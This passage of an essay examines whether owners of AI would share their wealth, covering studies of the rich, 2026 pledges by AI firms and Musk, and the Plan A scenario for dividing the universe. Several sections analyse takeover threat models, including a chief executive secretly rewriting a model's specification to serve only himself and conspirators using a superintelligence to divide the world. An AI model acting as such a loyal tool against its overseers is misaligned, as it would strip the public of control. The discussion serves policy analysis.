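When each dollar given up provides more to the recipient, people who want a larger combined total give more, but those who want equality give less because a smaller gift is enough to equalize the amounts.

Yale students preferred a larger total to equality by about four to one. Berkeley undergraduates did so by three to two, and a broad sample of American adults split evenly. *Study suggests elite in US favor efficiency over equality* (2015) also reports that the Yale students were much more likely to make purely selfish choices. The students who showed more concern for equality in the laboratory were more likely to take jobs at nonprofit organisations.

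People with these tastes might accept enormous inequality. Their usual objection to redistribution is that it shrinks the total, and full automation would weaken that objection. But they would still have little reason to support redistribution unless they thought money did more good for the poor than for the rich.

*Wealthy Americans and Redistribution* (2023), by Alain Cohn and three colleagues, studied well-off people from roughly the top 5 per cent of Americans. They decided how to divide earnings between two other workers, so their own money was not at stake. They chose more unequal divisions than other Americans did, and participants who tolerated more inequality also tended to oppose government redistribution. The difference came mainly from people who had become rich during their lives, while those who had grown up rich were closer to other Americans. People who became rich may believe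 more strongly that others could do the same. If so, the founders of AI companies may be less willing to equalise than their grandchildren, although the grandchildren would have had longer to get used to their wealth.

### Whether money makes people less kind

A well-known group of studies suggests that wealth itself makes people selfish. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported that at a busy crossroads in California, about 30 per cent of drivers in the most expensive-looking cars cut in front of others, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those in the cheapest. In their laboratory, people who thought of themselves as upper class took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

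Larger studies have mostly failed to support the general claim that richer people are less generous. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer and two colleagues analysed large national surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. They found that people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income and volunteered more. In 2020 a team led by Angelos Stamos twice repeated an experiment in which Piff had found poorer people more generous, and did not find the effect. A 2025 review of results from more than two million people, led by Junhui Wu, found a correlation of about 0.07 between higher class and helping others. The correlation is real but tiny, accounting for less than half of one per cent of the differences in how much people help.

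PsyPost describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that found people of higher status were more generous with their money but less generous with their time. The finding about money is the relevant one for a guaranteed minimum.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tried to find out whether rich people are kinder or can just afford to be. In a Dutch city, they delivered misaddressed envelopes to rich and poor households and counted how many came back. People could see through the envelopes that some held a €5 or €20 note and others a bank transfer card that only the named person could use. The households didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't trying to impress a researcher.

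Rich households returned far more envelopes than poor ones. But poor households were more tempted to keep the cash, and they returned fewer envelopes as payday receded and money ran short. Once the researchers allowed for both pressures, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about other people. This supports one part of Alexander's view, that people give more when giving is a smaller sacrifice. It also suggests that unusually kind people aren't more likely to become rich and that wealth doesn't make people unusually kind, at least among the ordinary rich living in large houses in a Dutch city.

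In one experiment, Ryan Dwyer, Elizabeth Dunn and two colleagues gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries and asked them to spend it within three months. On average, participants spent more than $6,400 to benefit other people, including about $1,700 on gifts to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post about their spending on Twitter and the others to keep it private. The two groups were about equally generous, so a wish for public credit explains little of their generosity. But "other people" included family and friends, and the participants knew the money was a gift from two rich donors.

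Money may change people's politics more than their private generosity. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British lottery winners and found that they became more likely to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Bigger prizes had a larger effect. Because luck decides who wins, this is better evidence about the effect of money than a comparison of rich and poor people. Someone who becomes rich might therefore give as generously as before but still vote against redistributive taxes.

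Power over others may do more harm than money. In an experiment by Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues, leaders chose how much they and their followers would earn, and some options paid the leader more at the group's expense. Leaders with three followers and more options chose these more often than leaders with one follower and fewer options. Leaders who had scored as more honest beforehand were less selfish at first, but became more selfish as the game went on. The leaders were students and the game was short, so it is weak evidence of what decades of power would do. But the researchers assigned power at random, so the difference can't come from selfish people seeking it out.

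### How much the richest give

Few people with a billion dollars give away half of it, though they could still buy almost anything with the rest. Bridgespan, which advises donors, estimated that American families with more than $500 million gave 1.2 per cent of their assets to charity in 2017. Investments usually grow by several times that percentage each year. A family that earned 8 per cent a year and gave away 1.2 per cent would be about 2.7 times as rich after 15 years.

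*Forbes* magazine scores the 400 richest Americans by the share of their fortune they have given away over their lifetimes. It doesn't count money still held in their own foundations. In recent years, well over a hundred have received the lowest score, for giving less than 1 per cent, and only about ten have received the highest, for giving 20 per cent or more.

Under full automation, even these giving habits might be enough to fund a guaranteed minimum. Owners who earned 8 per cent on their wealth and gave away 1.2 per cent of it would give 15 per cent of their income, far more than the 1 per cent of output needed after 100-fold growth. The bigger worry is where the money would go, since today's large gifts go mostly to universities, hospitals and the donors' own foundations.

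The best-known attempt to increase giving by the wealthy is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed. The promise is moral and has no legal force.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, found that 32 of the 57 original American signatories were still billionaires. The combined wealth of those 32 had risen by 283 per cent since 2010, or 166 per cent after inflation. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, only eight had given away half their wealth. Laura and John Arnold were the only living signatories the institute found who had already done so. It estimated that about 80 per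 cent of the original signatories' gifts had gone to private foundations, which donors often control and which can spend the money slowly.

The living signatories may still keep their word by leaving the money in their wills. The record of those who have died is harder to excuse, because they can no longer give. The growth in signatories' wealth also shows how someone can sincerely intend to give away a fortune and end up with a larger one. Slow giving is only a little better than none for people who need help now.

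### Gifts that gave up control

A few people have gone much further, and their gifts resemble some of the earlier variations on the "equalise" button. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, secretly transferred nearly all of it to a foundation in 1984. The public didn't find out until 1997, so he can't have done it mainly for fame. He gave away about $8 billion and kept around $2 million.

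MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon when she divorced Jeff Bezos, had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025. She usually lets recipients decide how to spend the money, giving up control that most donors keep. She was still one of the richest women in the world because Amazon's shares had risen so much.

In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a council of 50 residents, chosen to resemble the population, decide who would receive €25 million, about 90 per cent of her inheritance. The council divided the money among 77 organisations. Engelhorn said the state should have taxed the inheritance and that she had no right to decide alone what to do with it.

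When Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, gave the company away in 2022, his family kept some control of it. The family gave 98 per cent of the company, all of it non-voting stock, to an organisation that fights climate change. The other 2 per cent, the voting stock, went to a trust that the family helps to run. Chouinard wanted to keep later owners from abandoning the company's aims, which is a good reason to hold on to the votes, but an owner who enjoyed power would have chosen the same arrangement.

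These cases show that some very rich people will give away nearly everything. Since one generous owner may be enough to fund a minimum, rare examples matter more here than in most debates. But Feeney was worth billions, not trillions, and Engelhorn's inheritance would hardly be noticeable among the fortunes of AI founders.

### What AI owners promised in 2026

Several people and companies that are getting rich from AI have promised to share. The main promises differ in how firm they are, whom they would help, and who would stay in charge.

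| Promise | What could still change it | Who would benefit | Who keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 5% of its shares to a fund | A stockholder vote, and the board for any later additions | No named recipients; perhaps workers who lose jobs to AI | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic's founders: 80% of their wealth | The founders themselves | Causes they choose | The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
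| SpaceX and Musk: one share each per child's account | Outside approvals; Musk's half waits until June 2027 | American children with accounts | Musk keeps about 82% of the votes |
| OpenAI Foundation: at least $1 billion in a year | The foundation's directors | Medical research, workers, communities and AI safety measures | The foundation appoints OpenAI's board |

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund on 18 October. The company gave the 5 per cent "subject to stockholder approval", and its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. It can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts.

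The total that could be added later depends on how the company counts each 50 per cent increase in its value. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable as the baseline, measuring each increase from the previous step would give five steps, and the fund could reach 15 per cent. Counting each step as half of the original baseline would give 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41 per cent. Either way, the board could decline to add anything.

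The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form so that it could switch between ways of giving. This flexibility also makes it harder to hold the fund to its purpose. Such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). As of October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, who would receive money or what the baseline was, though it promised more details within months.

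Mark Zuckerberg has used that freedom to change which causes he funds. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives, also through a limited liability company. The company first supported schools and housing as well as science, but has since shifted mostly to biology. Biology may well be the better cause, but the people who had relied on the other grants had no say in the change.

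Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported in June, compared with the tenth in Alexander's joke about Dario Amodei. Anthropic says the founders' promises, employees' pledges and the new fund together amount to roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares. If the founders kept the promise, they would still be extremely rich in a fast-growing economy. Someone who gave away 80 per cent and then saw the remainder grow 100-fold would have 20 times as much as before the gift.

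Anthropic's founders would not necessarily lose any power by giving away money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the company had five classes of stock when it began selling shares to the public in November, and offered buyers only one. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders' joint company holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders can therefore give away money and still keep that share's votes.

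The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, provides a check on that power by electing a majority of the board. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust chooses only three of the seven directors on its own. Its choice of the seventh, who may break ties, also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

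An older arrangement failed that test. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. After years of political disputes, Unilever removed the brand's chief executive and then spun off its whole ice-cream business (Fortune, 2026). However, Unilever never shared the board's aims, whereas Anthropic's founders designed their own trust.

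### Shares for American children

In October, Elon Musk promised to give a SpaceX share directly to every child in the United States. SpaceX had absorbed his AI company, xAI, earlier in the year. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put the cost at about $10.8 billion, or 1 per cent of his SpaceX holdings. In November, the company said it would give a share too.

The shares will go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the government set up for children under a 2025 law. There are nearly 70 million of them. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, calculates that two shares were worth about $255 per child in late November, or nearly $18 billion altogether. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which lowers every existing shareholder's stake by about 0.5 per cent. Musk owns about 45 per cent of the company, so he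 bears almost half of that cost and other investors bear the rest.

Once the shares arrive, they belong to the children and Musk can't take them back, which makes the gift more secure than a fund the giver owns. Until then, the gift is less certain. SpaceX (2026) announced its contribution to every "currently active" account, but warned that it depends on approvals from governments and others, and accepted no duty to update the statement unless the law requires it. Lin notes that the company hasn't said whether this includes accounts that no parent has claimed. Families generally can't sell the shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

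Musk has since promised another share every year. At November's price, that would be worth about $127 a year to each child. If SpaceX's share price rose 100-fold, the yearly gift would be worth nearly $13,000. Because Musk gave a fixed number of shares rather than a fixed number of dollars, the plan could grow into something like Alexander's minimum for children.

The gift would barely affect who runs SpaceX. The new shares carry one vote each and other shares carry ten, so the company's half of the gift would lower existing holders' voting power by only about 0.1 per cent. Musk would still have about 82 per cent of the votes, and the seventy million children who own a stake would have almost no influence.

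The gift of SpaceX shares also excludes children in other countries, such as Malawi, where $255 would go much further. In early 2025, while leading a government cost-cutting drive, Musk helped to close USAID, the agency that distributed most American foreign aid. He called it wasteful and corrupt, so this doesn't show that he wanted foreigners to be poor. But his actions in government probably affected the world's poorest people more than anything he has given.

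Other donors to the accounts have aimed at poorer children, at least within the United States. Michael and Susan Dell are giving $250 each to 25 million children in areas where the median income is below $150,000. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has pledged more than two million of her shares, which will go first to children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas.

### OpenAI's foundation and the case for taxes

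The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, received about 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $130 billion, when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation said it would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and to protection against the risks of AI, but it gave no timetable. In March 2026, according to EconoTimes, it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That minimum is less than 1 per cent of the stake's value at the restructuring.

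A nonprofit already owns this wealth, so no individual has to be persuaded to give it up. The foundation also appoints the company's directors, so in principle the charity has authority over the business. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The people deciding how much to give away were therefore mostly the people responsible for the company's growth.

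Amodei doesn't think gifts will be enough. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that a large basic income for everyone might be part of the answer once AI can do most work, but only a small part, because people also need meaning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that rich people have a duty to help, and criticised those in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as useless. But he also called for progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He warned other billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, an angry public would impose a badly designed one.

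That warning appeals to fear, much as Earl Grey did in 1831, and it works only while the public can still impose a tax. Amodei acknowledged a version of this problem when he wrote that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. His support for taxes that would cost him a great deal is some evidence that he is sincere, but it's weaker evidence than a payment would be, because he can support a tax without expecting it to pass.

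Gates has given away more than almost anyone and still puts taxes ahead of charity. In 2017 he proposed taxing robots that replace workers. In 2019 he wrote that the rich, including himself, should pay more, especially on income from capital. When he announced in 2025 that he would give away virtually all his remaining wealth by 2045, he added that no foundation could make up for the cuts governments were making to foreign aid. He expects his foundation to spend about $200 billion over those 20 years, while rich countries' governments gave more than $200 billion in foreign aid in 2023 alone.

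### Who would end up on top

None of the people in these studies owns anything close to a tenth of the world. Anyone who eventually does may differ from the Dutch millionaires in ways that affect how much they share. The millionaires don't have to defeat anyone to stay rich, but the most ruthless competitor might win a contest for control of advanced AI.

Even a small advantage adds up over repeated rounds of a contest. If one candidate in 20 were ruthless, and ruthless candidates were 20 per cent more likely to survive each round, about a quarter of those left after ten rounds would be ruthless. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how an accurate study of average rich people could still mislead us about the winner.

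Research on ordinary workplaces is fairly reassuring. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured the personalities of American students and, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had no more power than anyone else. They gained some influence by intimidating others but lost about as much because they made few allies. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and two colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.07, between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader.

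The trouble is that the selfish people in Anderson's study failed because they needed allies. Someone who commanded obedient machines would need far fewer.

The rules of the contest also affect who enters it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and three colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, which has much less corruption, the more honest students wanted to work for the state. Dishonest people seem to choose jobs where they can profit from dishonesty. Similarly, if courts and voters still restrained a country's AI companies, running one might attract people who wanted to build something useful, but if its leader could rule without restraint, the job would attract people who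 wanted to rule.

Someone who took power by force would differ even more from the people in these studies. No signatory of the Giving Pledge got their fortune by seizing a country, and nobody has run the dictator game with people who seized power. Dictators' public record is worse than that of rich people in democracies, but dictators also had to pay off rivals and armies, so their record doesn't show what they would have done with unlimited wealth and nobody to fear.

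Even today's AI owners aren't completely free to choose whether to share. Anthropic announced its fund a month before it sold shares to the public, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. SpaceX depends on government contracts, and Musk is putting his gift into accounts that carry the president's name. Both may be sincere, but both also gain from looking generous to customers, staff and politicians. A gift that continued after the giver no longer needed any of these groups would be much better evidence, but nobody can observe one yet.

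## What status motives imply for who holds power

Today's AI owners answer to boards, courts and voters, but some of them may one day be able to escape that control. Abundance might weaken greed as a motive for trying, because someone who already has everything money can buy would gain little by seizing more and could lose everything in a failed coup. But people also seek power for other reasons, so those without capital may still have reason to worry about who commands the machines.

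### Too much to lose

The political scientist Adam Przeworski used similar reasoning to explain why rich democracies last. In 1997 he and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Przeworski later modelled a possible explanation, in which the richer both sides are, the less either gains by taking everything, while a fight remains as dangerous as before.

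Alexander made a similar case about AI companies, in reply to the LessWrong essay that scoffed at the idea that shares could buy galaxies. He doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, could secretly rewrite the specification its models are trained to follow so that they served only him. Altman would need the help of his safety staff, and by Alexander's account the last two or three safety teams criticised him, left and founded competitors. Alexander compares the plot to a hospital director trying to have staff poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes. Alexander thinks only an extreme megalomaniac would risk prison rather than accept a trillion dollars. Another participant answered that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with being "King of the Lightcone", the ruler of everything humanity could ever reach.

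An invented example shows when each of them would be right. Suppose an owner's life as a very rich citizen is worth 100 to them and a failed coup, ending in prison or death, is worth 0. Supreme power is worth 100 + *v*. Their material wants are already saturated, so *v* measures only the pleasure of ruling. If a coup succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth attempting when

$$p\,(100+v) > 100, \quad\text{or}\quad v > \frac{100\,(1-p)}{p}$$

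At even odds of success, the owner would have to enjoy ruling as much as everything else in their life combined. At 90 per cent, *v* need only exceed 11, and at 99 per cent, about 1. Abundance reduces what a plotter gains, but obedient machines could also remove most of the risk, in which case a very slight taste for command would be enough to make a plot worthwhile.

The penalty for failure matters just as much. If a failed plotter lost only their job and kept their fortune, so that failure was worth 95, anyone whose *v* was above 5 would be tempted to plot at even odds. Alexander wasn't sure which crime a secret rewrite would be. He suggested conspiracy to commit treason or, failing that, a breach of a Californian law with a maximum fine of $100,000.

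### Why the very rich might still want to rule

Many people seek political office even though they must already have all the material goods they want. Daniel Krcmaric and two colleagues found in 2023 that over 11 per cent of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. Some of them presumably wanted to protect their businesses or serve the public, and standing for election is very different from staging a coup, but their wealth had not ended their interest in power.

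Rank is one reason the rich might still seek power, because abundance doesn't make first place less scarce. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the group behind Plan A, describes a future where tycoons become trillionaires and still rank below the "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". An owner who cares about rank would not be satisfied with being the richest person in that world. They might settle for being the best at something else, as Nozick hoped, but a ruler can interfere in every other contest without facing interference in their own.

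Owners may also fear what a rival would do to them. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that a rival will seize power if the owner does not, and that life under the rival would be worth 0. Standing aside is then worth 50, and even an owner who took no pleasure in ruling would attempt any coup that had a better than even chance of success. If life under the rival would be worth 90, standing aside is worth 95, and the same owner would need a chance of success above 95 per cent. Making defeat safe therefore does more to discourage coups than making owners richer. A guaranteed minimum could help, because it would protect defeated owners as well as the poor, but only if they trusted the winner to keep paying it.

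The 1995 palace coup in Qatar shows how hard it is to tell fear from ambition. Crown Prince Hamad already ran much of the government of a very rich state and stood to inherit the throne. He still deposed his father, who had himself taken power from a cousin in 1972. Hamad may have been impatient, or he may have feared that his father would name a different heir.

People can also seize power because they think somebody worse will take it if they don't. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 publication that contains Plan A, warns that the race to superintelligence could leave a tiny group, or one person, in command of the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies understand this. They may be continuing because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. Such a person could be generous, modest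 and satisfied with his wealth, and still think he has a duty to build superintelligence first.

The richest citizens are also vulnerable to the state. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and most of his oil company went to a state-owned rival. In 2017 Saudi Arabia's crown prince locked up princes and businessmen, including the billionaire investor Alwaleed bin Talal, in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. The government said it recovered more than $100 billion in the settlements that followed. An owner who wants only safety could conclude from such cases that a fortune is safe only if its owner commands the police.

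A guaranteed minimum would make wealth less useful for dominating people, because nobody would need an owner's money. An owner who still wanted to dominate others would have to compel obedience by law or by force. Sharing the abundance could therefore make control of the state more attractive to owners like this, who should not have it. That is no reason to leave people poor, but a generous minimum needs to come with limits on rulers' power.

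### Whether property rights would bind a ruler

The essay that Alexander was answering argues that property rests on force. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish took it because they had better weapons. The essay also argues that if an AI company's chief executive had secretly made a superintelligence loyal to himself, he would probably not step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him.

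One reader replied that animals respect territory without courts. Wolves with tracking collars roam throughout their own pack's land but turn back at the boundary. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained such behaviour with a game in which two animals want something worth *V*, and the loser of a fight loses *C* through injury. If the animals are equally matched, each gains (*V* − *C*)/2 on average from fighting, which is negative when *C* is greater than *V*. Both then do better by following a convention, such as letting whichever arrived first keep the territory.

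The convention depends on the two sides being roughly equal. A challenger who wins with probability *p* gains by attacking if *p* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the harm from injury. If the harm is twice the value of the prize, the challenger needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning. A wolf rarely has such good odds against a neighbouring pack, but a person with a superintelligent army would have far better odds against everyone else. The reader suggested that strong parties might still respect the weak to preserve a convention they rely on among themselves. That sometimes happens, as when a large company obeys a court that finds for a customer, but in that case a state can enforce the ruling.

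Property might therefore survive among a few people who could hurt each other. One participant imagined a group of conspirators who control a superintelligence and divide the universe among themselves. They would build new AIs that obey each owner within their own portion and stop anyone from interfering with the others. The participant thought it possible but unlikely that shareholdings would guide the split. The writer Tomas Bjartur objected that people conspiring against humanity would have no reason to be loyal to stockholders, and would more naturally divide everything equally. Somebody else pointed out that such a group would have to be very small, because any member might use the AI to get rid of the rest. In *AI 2027*, a committee guards against this by letting every member read the others' conversations with the AIs.

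None of this would protect people outside the group, whose shares would be worth only what the insiders chose to honour. In a satirical story by Vladlen Bakhnov, which a commenter posted in reply, the great powers divide up planets that nobody can yet reach. The president of a lesser state demands one because everyone else has one, and receives the sun. He then bills a small neighbour for its sunlight and threatens to bomb it if it doesn't pay. As in the story, people may want distant property purely for status, and it is worth little until somebody can enforce their claim to it.

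### How Plan A would hand out the universe

Plan A assumes that things go much better than this. In its scenario, America and China agree to slow down, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under joint supervision, and the epilogue describes how humanity divides up space. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the group moved the material on dividing space out of the main text because details of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

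Everybody receives a claim to an equal share, about one ten-billionth of what humanity can reach. That is rather less than one galaxy each, because only a few billion galaxies are close enough to reach. The epilogue mentions reserving a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, and it forbids slavery and torture everywhere. People may trade their claims for things on Earth, and the authors accept that the wealthy will end up controlling much of the universe.

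Patience explains much of the buying. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, so a claim there could not produce anything for its owner for at least 2.5 million years. Somebody who wants a house by the sea this year has good reason to sell. The buyers would be people who already have all the houses they want, or who care a lot about the distant future. Even if the first owners had equal claims, after enough sales the ownership of the universe would resemble the distribution of wealth on Earth in 2040.

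In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter doubted that most people would sell, since there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. Whether there is enough depends on how unequal Earth already is. Suppose the rich offer a tenth of the world's wealth and half of humanity accepts. Each seller gets a fifth of the average person's wealth, which is a poor price if most people own about the average. But if a few people own 99 per cent of everything, the same offer is about 20 times what a typical seller has. In a footnote to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, so few people would need to sell, though they might still do so to buy seafront property.

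Owning distant galaxies would hardly affect who rules Earth, because the owners could not get a fleet back to Earth for millions of years. But *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would control the future, since no economy confined to Earth could compete. Dividing the galaxies equally would therefore do little for people's independence if one company or country had already taken the Sun.

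### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic who complained of people dying a thousand times sooner would ban the sales. American law already bans the sale of Social Security benefits and most pension rights, so that people can't sign away their retirement income. Plan A considers a waiting period before people could sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

History suggests that a waiting period would not be enough. In 1887 the United States began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots, which the owners could not sell for 25 years. By 1934, Native Americans' land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. The government had sold much of the lost land to settlers as "surplus", and many families had sold their plots or lost them to unpaid taxes once the protection ended.

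A later law did better. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by creating companies and giving their shares to Alaska Natives, who could not sell them for 20 years. In 1987, before the ban expired, Congress extended it unless a company's own shareholders voted to lift it. Nearly all the companies have kept the ban and still belong to Native shareholders. But children born after the 1971 law received no shares automatically. Many could get them only by inheritance or if existing shareholders voted to include them. Any scheme that gives the universe to the people alive in 2040 would have the same flaw on a far larger scale.

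The critic's main warning is Russia, where people sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. A ban on sales would have helped, but even if Russians had kept every voucher, some of the largest fortunes would still have been made. In 1995 the government pledged its stakes in big oil and metal companies to a few banks in return for loans, through auctions that insiders rigged. Khodorkovsky got his oil company that way. Eight years later the government, which had stronger police, took it from him.

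### Leaving most of it for later

The critic's other proposal is to distribute only the resources within 1,000 light years now, and to allocate each further shell of 1,000 light years through a later contest or civic process. The first round would cover roughly ten million stars, or one for every thousand people. Even a dim star would give each of its thousand people more than a million times as much power as all of humanity uses today, so nobody would suffer by waiting. The supplement to Plan A mentions a similar scheme, which would distribute a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

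Later rounds would also lower the stakes of the current contest. If people believe that what they own when superintelligence arrives will fix their family's place forever, they have a reason to take reckless bets and fight any safety rule that delays their gains. Someone who cares about rank has the most to gain from a last gamble, because second place would be permanent. Plan A also warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the shares, they will spend the crucial years competing for position. The critic thinks the epilogue makes this worse by letting people buy galaxies, and doubts that setting aside a tenth for altruists would help much, since people could fake altruism.

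Some competition over space has already begun. In a proclamation on 3 November 2026, President Trump called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in outer space and declared the whole solar system open to development (Novelly 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with the treaty than public ones. If so, the treaty would restrain governments more than it would companies such as SpaceX.

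In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. They also discuss how rivals might fight back, for example by jamming satellites or striking launch sites. *How to make the future better* argues that grabbing unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. Abundance doesn't ease this contest, because growth itself widens the gap between rivals. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years.

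Countries can quickly divide up territory they know little about. *Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a result. But the treaty bound only Spain and Portugal. France, England and the Netherlands ignored it and founded colonies wherever they could hold them.

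Later rounds have their own weaknesses. A reader pointed out that people might copy themselves, or raise vast numbers of loyal children, to claim more in the next round. The critic would count all copies of a person as one, but this does not solve the problem of the children. A more basic problem is that the winners of the first round might cancel the second, since an owner who had used the first ten million stars to build an army would not need to take part in a civic process.

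### The case for letting people trade

One of the Plan A authors defended the epilogue in the Alignment Forum discussion as a concrete illustration. That author thinks that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AIs wise enough to answer them, and that building such AIs may be very difficult. The authors also think voters are unlikely to accept massive redistribution of existing wealth, and the critic agrees. Giving everyone an equal share of things that nobody yet owns avoids that dispute. The rich can accept this because it takes nothing from them, and may do so more readily if they can buy more later.

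A ban on trade would also leave people worse off by their own standards. Suppose one person wants a long life on Earth among friends, and another wants to fill galaxies with happy minds. If they can trade, the first gets more of the solar system and the second gets another galaxy. Under a ban, the first owns a galaxy they will never use. Distance weakens the critic's reply that nearly everybody would find some use for their share, if only to mine it and send the output home. Mining might work for a nearby star, but it makes little sense for a galaxy millions of light years away, and the expansion of the universe would make the return journey from the farthest galaxies impossible.

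A narrower rule than a ban on sales might keep most of the benefits of trade. People could trade distant galaxies freely, but there would be a cap on how much of the solar system any one owner could hold. The cap would do nothing about unequal lifespans, the critic's main complaint, but it would address power more directly than a ban.

Some participants objected less to unequal shares than to what owners would do with them. One expected people to keep their claims so that new forms of life could worship them. For an owner who enjoys dominating others, this might be the most attractive thing about owning a galaxy. Rules against slavery and torture would not obviously prevent it, since the owner could design subjects who enjoyed serving. A defender of the plan suggested adding a right to leave, but that would do little for subjects designed never to want to leave. The defender also compared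 the scheme to the settlement of Europe's religious wars, in which people who thought each other damned agreed to tolerate one another.

### A guard on every ship

Whatever the shares are, somebody has to enforce them, and on Earth Plan A gives this job to AIs. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, around 2040, the AIs get the final say over weapons such as nuclear missiles, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. If a president attempted a coup, the missiles would not launch. Control of these weapons would no longer depend on whether soldiers obey or refuse orders, but on whether the AIs are loyal to the rules or to a person.

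Space is harder to police. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and would then have little reason to punish anybody. The essay develops a suggestion from the Plan A supplement that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent guardian, which would keep an unbeatable military advantage in the colony the probe founded. The guardian would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, wasting whole stars in a race to claim more, and causing suffering on an astronomical scale. No new probe could leave the colony without a copy of the guardian. The guardians could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes for shared aims.

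Such a guardian would make small claims as safe as large ones, so the owner of one galaxy would have nothing to fear from a neighbour with a thousand. Later rounds of allocation could go ahead even if the winners of the first round objected. The guardian would also end the wasteful part of any race for rank. But it would protect whatever distribution it started with, however unfair, and a flaw shared by all the copies could ruin every colony at once. Forethought suggests using several designs, though each extra design adds another chance of a fatal mistake. Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would stick to a few narrow rules.

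The proposal also creates an enormous prize for anyone who wants to dominate others. Whoever wrote the guardians' rules before the first probe left would govern every colony for as long as the guardians lasted. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to write the rules after long reflection, and would let voters everywhere add to them. It also suggests that the guardians might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. These precautions are sensible, but people have to agree on them before anyone is strong enough to write the rules alone.

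### Income, assets or control

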